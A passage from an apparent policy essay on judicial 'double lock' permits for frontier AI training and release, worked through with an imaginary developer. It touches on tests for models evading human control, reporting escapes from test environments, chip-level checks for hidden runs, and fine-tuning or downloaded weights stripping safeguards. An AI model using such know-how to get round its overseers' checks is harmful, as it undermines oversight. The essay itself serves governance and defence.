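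ARI's plan deals with this by sending fees through a fund that the regulator controls. It also limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer, rotates auditors and government examiners, and restricts moves between examiners and developers. The income limit could not be very strict while there are so few developers. If an auditor's only clients are five developers, at least one must provide 20% or more of its income, so a 10% limit would force it to find other clients or close.

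The more promising protection is to have two auditors. If enough private firms qualify, ARI would let the developer choose one auditor for each type of risk and have the government assign the other. A marked difference between their findings would lead to a review, and a firm that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. A lenient auditor would therefore risk exposure in every audit. IPCO's judges do not face that risk with every warrant, because a second judge does not routinely decide the same one. But both auditors could still miss something the developer had hidden.

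## A training run and a model release put through the model

None of the plans from 2026 would require a developer to get a judge's approval before an ordinary training run or release. Suppose Parliament did require approval, first from a technical regulator (the first lock) and then from a judge (the second). Inspectors would work in the same organisation as the judge, as they do at IPCO. Kestrel, an imaginary British developer that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, wants to train its largest model so far and then sell access to it.

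### When Kestrel has to apply

The law first has to define which companies it covers. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds cover Kestrel but exclude universities and small start-ups.

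The law must then specify which of Kestrel's projects need a permit. The amount of computing is a convenient test because the company knows it before the run starts. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating particular abilities would be more direct, but these often become clear only after training.

A fixed compute threshold would soon cover many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the number of public models above 10^25 operations at about 30, with two above 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. If the threshold were instead a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far, they expected it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

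A threshold that rises with the largest run eventually exempts models that once needed a permit, even though they may be just as dangerous as before. Those models also become cheaper to train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take under 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the EU's threshold.

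De Mooy therefore treats computing power as an initial filter rather than a definition of risk. A workable law could require permits for training runs based on the computing power they use, and for releases based on test results.

| What Kestrel wants to do | What triggers the duty | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Train a fairly large model | More than 10^25 operations | Nobody, but Kestrel must notify the regulator |
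| Train one of the largest models | At least a tenth of the computing in the largest known run | Regulator and judge |
| Use a model for its own AI research | Test results above a published level | Regulator, with frequent inspection |
| Offer a model online | The model needed a training permit, or tests show a listed danger | Regulator and judge |
| Publish a model's weights | Same as for an online service | Regulator and judge, with no emergency route |
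| Retrain a released model or give it new tools | New tests show a materially greater danger | Regulator and judge |

The notice in the first row would add little work for companies that sell in Europe. Developers must already notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The regulator would count all the computing used to develop a model, including the computing used for any earlier model it builds on, so that Kestrel could not avoid a permit by splitting one run into several.

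### The application to train

Kestrel plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which will take 100 days and cost $400 million. Two months before the start, it files a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already prepare these. Belfield suggests that a developer's version should cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the security of its information, and plans for testing. Kestrel's file contains:

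- results from smaller models that it trained with the same methods, and a forecast of how the large one will score on tests for biological weapons, hacking, evading human control and automating AI research
- a list of everyone who can reach the weights, and how the company would notice a theft
- the points during the run at which it will stop and test the model
- the best evidence against its own case, including objections from its staff

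The cloud company and the outside testers send their records directly to the regulator and the judge, so that these overseers don't depend only on the AI developer for the facts. MI5 misled its overseers for years while it controlled the facts they saw.

The regulator has 30 days to decide whether to grant a permit. It tests the smaller models itself and checks how accurate Kestrel's past forecasts were. If it refuses, Kestrel can appeal. If it decides to grant the permit, it writes down its reasons and conditions, and the judge has ten working days to approve or refuse.

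### What the judge has to decide

A surveillance warrant must be necessary and proportionate, and this test is hard to apply to AI. The state has to show that it needs to read someone's messages, but companies do not normally have to prove that anyone needs their products. If Kestrel had to prove this, the regulator would be deciding whether the country needed another AI model. Proportionality would mean weighing a small chance of catastrophe against ordinary benefits, and no court has said how small the chance must be.

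Parliament could avoid some of this by writing a narrower test. The regulator might have to satisfy itself of four things before granting a permit:

- its estimate of the risk from each listed danger is within a limit that Parliament has approved
- someone independent of Kestrel has tested the safeguards on which the estimate relies
- Kestrel can stop the activity and would notice if it needed to
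- the conditions are no heavier than the danger requires

The judge would then ask whether the evidence supports each conclusion, whether the regulator answered the objections, and whether a narrower permit would do.

A judge can do some of this without technical training. Suppose the regulator accepts that the new model will score under 35% on a test of virus design, where 50% is the danger level. Three smaller models, each trained with ten times the computing power of the one before, scored 5%, 12% and 31%. The judge can ask why the next score should rise by less than four points.

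The judge would be much less useful if the test itself were flawed, perhaps because its questions left out the hardest step in making a virus. Courts handle difficult science in patent and medical cases, but each side in those cases usually has its own expert. The opponent appointed to argue against each permit, a role like Jason Beer's in the Apple case, would need an expert too. Two independent technical assessors could also sit with the judge.

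Judges would be less short of time than they are at IPCO. Three part-time judges, each working 80 days a year, could spend six days on each of 40 applications.

However, the judge can rely only on the evidence in the regulator's file. The Institute for Security and Technology says the pre-release evaluation in the American framework it reviewed would constrain developers only as far as the testing body's capacity allowed. A British judge could refuse a permit because the regulator had run too few tests, but could not run the missing ones.

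The risk estimates would also be very uncertain. Two honest experts might differ by a factor of 100 on the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic, and the judge could check their reasoning but not determine which of them was right. Published decisions, like those of Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, would gradually show developers what counts as enough evidence, though the first few applicants would not have that guidance.

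### What happens during the run

A permit granted before training depends on a forecast, and the model may develop abilities that nobody predicted. The conditions therefore include hold points. After 10%, 30% and 60% of the computing, Kestrel must save a copy of the model and test it. If the scores are within the forecast, Kestrel can continue without asking anyone. If they are higher, it must stop and tell the regulator within 24 hours. It can then resume only with a changed permit and the judge's approval.

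At a hold point, a half-trained model may fail a test that it would pass after further training on following instructions or using tools. Kestrel should therefore give each saved copy a little of that training before testing it, which adds cost but makes the result more informative.

Inspectors visit at each hold point and at least once without warning. They compare the cloud company's bills with Kestrel's records, read staff messages about failed tests, and hire specialists to try to steal the weights. They could also check for hidden runs with a method Belfield describes, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, Kestrel may be using it for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but nothing about the work it is doing.

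Kestrel must also report within 24 hours any attempt to steal the weights and any escape by the model from its test environment, even if no one broke a rule. It has ten working days to report lesser faults, such as a missing log.

A named Kestrel executive can stop the run at any time. The lead inspector can order a halt of up to 72 hours. The regulator can order a longer one, but a judge must approve it within three working days. At $4 million a day, a three-day halt would cost Kestrel up to $12 million, and probably less because it could use the chips for other work. Kestrel could then resume the run from the last saved copy. A mistaken halt is therefore fairly cheap, although a hostile regulator could do real damage by ordering halts repeatedly.

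Stopping the run does not get rid of the model, and Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, a government may never be able to prove to others that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. A regulator can find and watch the few huge data centres needed for training much more easily than every small group of chips that could run a stolen copy. This is a good reason to require approval before training.

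### The application to release

Five months later, Kestrel has test results in place of its forecasts. It asks for permission to offer the model online to everyone, give 50 security companies a less restricted version, and publish the weights. The regulator approves all three requests.

The appointed opponent points out that every safety result relies on filters that Kestrel runs on its own servers. Anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without those filters. The judge approves the online service and the version for security companies, but does not allow Kestrel to publish the weights because the regulator's evidence does not address publication. Partial approval, which American and Canadian judges already use, lets Kestrel start selling the model while it gathers more evidence.

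What happens after a missed deadline should also depend on the kind of release. De Mooy's default, which allows release when time runs out, is reasonable for an online service that Kestrel could withdraw later, but reckless for published weights. Even a month online can do lasting harm, for example if criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, so the law might allow only a limited service when the deadline passes.

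### Changes after approval

Developers and users can make a model more dangerous after its release without a large training run. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For Kestrel's model, that would be under 3 × 10^24 operations.

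EU rules would not cover most such changes by outsiders. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. For Kestrel's model, that threshold would be 10^26 operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the original developer's own later training never creates a new model, because it belongs to the same model's life cycle. That keeps the developer responsible, but a permit system would also need a trigger for a new decision, so Kestrel would have to repeat the danger tests after each significant change and return to the regulator if the scores rose materially.

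Kestrel could also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try many times. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds don't count the computing a model uses when it runs. An ability that normally takes 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model used far more computing on each answer. The permit should therefore state which tools the model had during the tests and how much computing it used per task. Kestrel would need new tests before selling anything beyond those limits.

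Some of the technology needed to enforce such limits already exists. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already used commercially. But none was adequate against a company or agency with the resources of a state, and fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model itself. The limits would therefore work fairly well for customers of Kestrel's online service but badly for people running a published copy.

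### Whom the judge protects

The double lock sends only approvals to a judge. When a minister approves a warrant, the state gains permission to intrude, so the judge protects the person under surveillance. When an AI regulator approves a permit, a company gains permission to do something risky. The same rule would protect the public if the regulator were too lenient, but it would not help a company if the regulator were too strict.

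This one-sidedness is tolerable in surveillance, because an agency that cannot persuade a minister is still part of the same government. But Kestrel might go bankrupt if a regulator wrongly refused to approve its only product. Parliament would have to decide whom the judge should protect and provide rights of appeal that fit that decision.

| Purpose | What goes to a judge | Who can appeal | What happens during the appeal |
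|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the company | Refusals, conditions and orders to stop | The developer | The restriction stays in force |
| Protect the public | Every permit | The appointed opponent | The developer waits |
| Protect both | All of these decisions | Both | The riskier activity waits |

Several of the options Anthropic offers would mainly protect companies. The agency would have to sue to impose a penalty or block a model, and an emergency restriction would lapse unless a court upheld it. Developers would get fast judicial review, and the agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. These rules would have helped Anthropic in its June dispute with the Commerce Department.

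Another of those options seems too lenient on developers. Under it, the agency could act only on listed failings, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an assessment that found a significant danger. If the agency's own staff found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had both missed, the agency could not block the model on that basis. The framework also gives no one a clear way to challenge an agency that approves too much.

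Appeals against a permit could help protect the public, but if anyone could bring one, Kestrel's competitors could easily delay its launch. Limiting appeals to the appointed opponent would prevent this, and campaign groups and scientists could send that person evidence. The opponent would need permission from a higher court and would have to appeal within a short deadline, perhaps ten working days.

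The standard of review could differ too. A company appealing a refusal could have a full hearing, with witnesses and a fresh decision on the evidence, because the public is no less safe while the company waits. An order to stop a running service needs a quick first decision and then the same full hearing. If the judge reviewed permits deferentially, the regulator would still make most technical choices.

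Protecting both sides seems best, and it should be affordable with about 40 applications a year. The main danger is that the judge gradually becomes the real regulator, because the losing side could appeal almost every important decision.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

Suppose the regulator approves 40 applications a year and two of them are unsafe. One application disclosed a fault that the regulator missed, and the other left its fault out. Forty is plausible if the law covers the 14 to 16 new models a year that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier. Each model would need a training permit and a release permit, which makes 28 to 32 applications, and later changes to models could account for the rest. The law would not cover some of those models, but the forecast also leaves out models that companies never release.

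| Arrangement | Unsafe applications stopped per year, on average |
|---|---|
| A judge who catches 80% of visible faults | 0.8 |
| A perfect judge | 1.0 |
| The 80% judge, with inspectors who uncover half of the hidden faults | 1.2 |
| A perfect judge with the same inspectors | 1.5 |

The third figure is 1.2 because the inspectors' findings still go to the judge. Inspectors make an average of 0.5 hidden faults visible each year, which brings the total to 1.5 visible faults, and the judge catches 80% of them. If inspectors could stop a project without the judge, the figure would be 1.3.

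With these numbers, adding inspectors prevents an extra 0.4 unsafe projects a year, twice as many as making the judge perfect.

The comparison depends heavily on how many faults are hidden. With the same judge and inspectors, inspection is the better improvement if more than a third of unsafe applications hide the fault, but improving the judge is better if only one in ten do. Nobody knows the share for AI, and MI5's scandals are a biased guide to it.

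The total is 1.2 only if inspectors find faults before they do any harm. If inspectors find half of these faults too late, the total falls to 1.0, the same as for a perfect judge without inspectors. Frequent visits during training are therefore more useful than a thorough audit a year after release.

The calculation also leaves out safe projects that the judge wrongly refuses. If the judge refused 5% of the 38 safe applications, that would be 1.9 a year, more than twice the number of unsafe ones stopped without inspectors. Most of those developers could presumably reapply with better evidence and lose only weeks. Developers might also file more honest applications if they knew that inspectors would compare them with internal records, which would leave fewer hidden faults to find.

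### Delay, rivals and moving abroad

The two decisions on each permit take about 44 days. Belfield notes that developers plan training runs at length and make only one or two a year, so the wait before a run need not delay Kestrel much. Kestrel could apply while it was still preparing its data and chips. The wait before a release is harder, because the model is finished and Kestrel loses sales every week. If Kestrel led its closest rival by six months, a 44-day wait would use up about a quarter of the lead. The regulator could shorten the wait by starting work on the results from the hold points before training ended.

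Anthropic's voluntary postponement of its next training run suggests that a leading developer might accept a wait of that length. But Anthropic chose when to wait, and a competitor with a product ready to sell would lose more by waiting.

Some people worry more about hostile governments than about commercial rivals. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. According to Stanton, he would combine regulation at home with controls on exporting chips to China, blocks on Chinese access to data centres elsewhere, and better protection against theft and copying. Better security would help regardless of what rivals did, since a lead is worth little if someone steals the weights. The chip and data-centre restrictions would help only as long as they kept enough chips out of China's reach.

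Barnett doubts that a country can hold back AI for long by itself, because it risks falling behind, and argues that lasting restraint needs international verification. That argument is about limits on how powerful AI may become. A six-week review would set a country back much less than such limits, though repeated refusals would add up to a similar setback.

Kestrel could also train its model in a country that does not require permits. Britain could still require a permit before the company sold the model to British customers, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the foreign data centre. The engineers might move as well. Belfield suggests making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight, and eventually letting only countries with certified rules import them. This would be a strong incentive, but Britain could not create it alone because it does not control the supply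 of chips.

A British double lock would therefore work mostly as a check on releases. Most leading developers are American, so permits for training would have far more effect under American law.

### Free speech and the powers of American agencies

American courts distrust prior restraint, which means blocking expression before it happens. The Supreme Court has not decided whether AI models count as speech. *Governing AI R&D* argues that the First Amendment probably does not protect a model's weights, because they instruct a machine rather than communicate ideas between people. The amendment probably does protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text people produce with a model.

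Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, it might accept a permit system with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. The double lock could provide the first three fairly easily. The fourth conflicts with making Kestrel prove that its model is safe. An American law could require the developer to file the evidence but make the regulator defend a refusal in court. If the evidence were too thin to decide either way, the British version would keep the model off the market, while the American version would allow its release.

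A court might also say that testing models for weapons instructions restricts speech because of its content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *Governing AI R&D* argues that it could probably do this for biological weapons. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Some judges might find the danger of losing control of AI too speculative, although the intrusions that AI developers disclosed in 2026 make it less speculative than when the paper appeared in 2025.

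Requiring approval to publish AI research would be much harder to defend. Under the 1971 Pentagon Papers ruling, the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. An American permit should therefore cover Kestrel's weights and services but not its scientific papers, even though a paper on cheaper training methods could help others build dangerous models below the threshold.

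Congress would also have to create the regulator's powers explicitly. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, agencies have needed clear authority from Congress to settle questions of major economic or political importance. The new agency would then have to make rules. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final version can take another 90. That adds up to as many as 240 days, not including the time to write the rules and answer the comments. A complicated rule can need 180 days of comment. Developers could release two or three generations of models in that time. To reduce this delay, Congress could write the listed dangers into the law and let the agency update the tests through a faster procedure. A court could strike out any test that had no reasonable basis.
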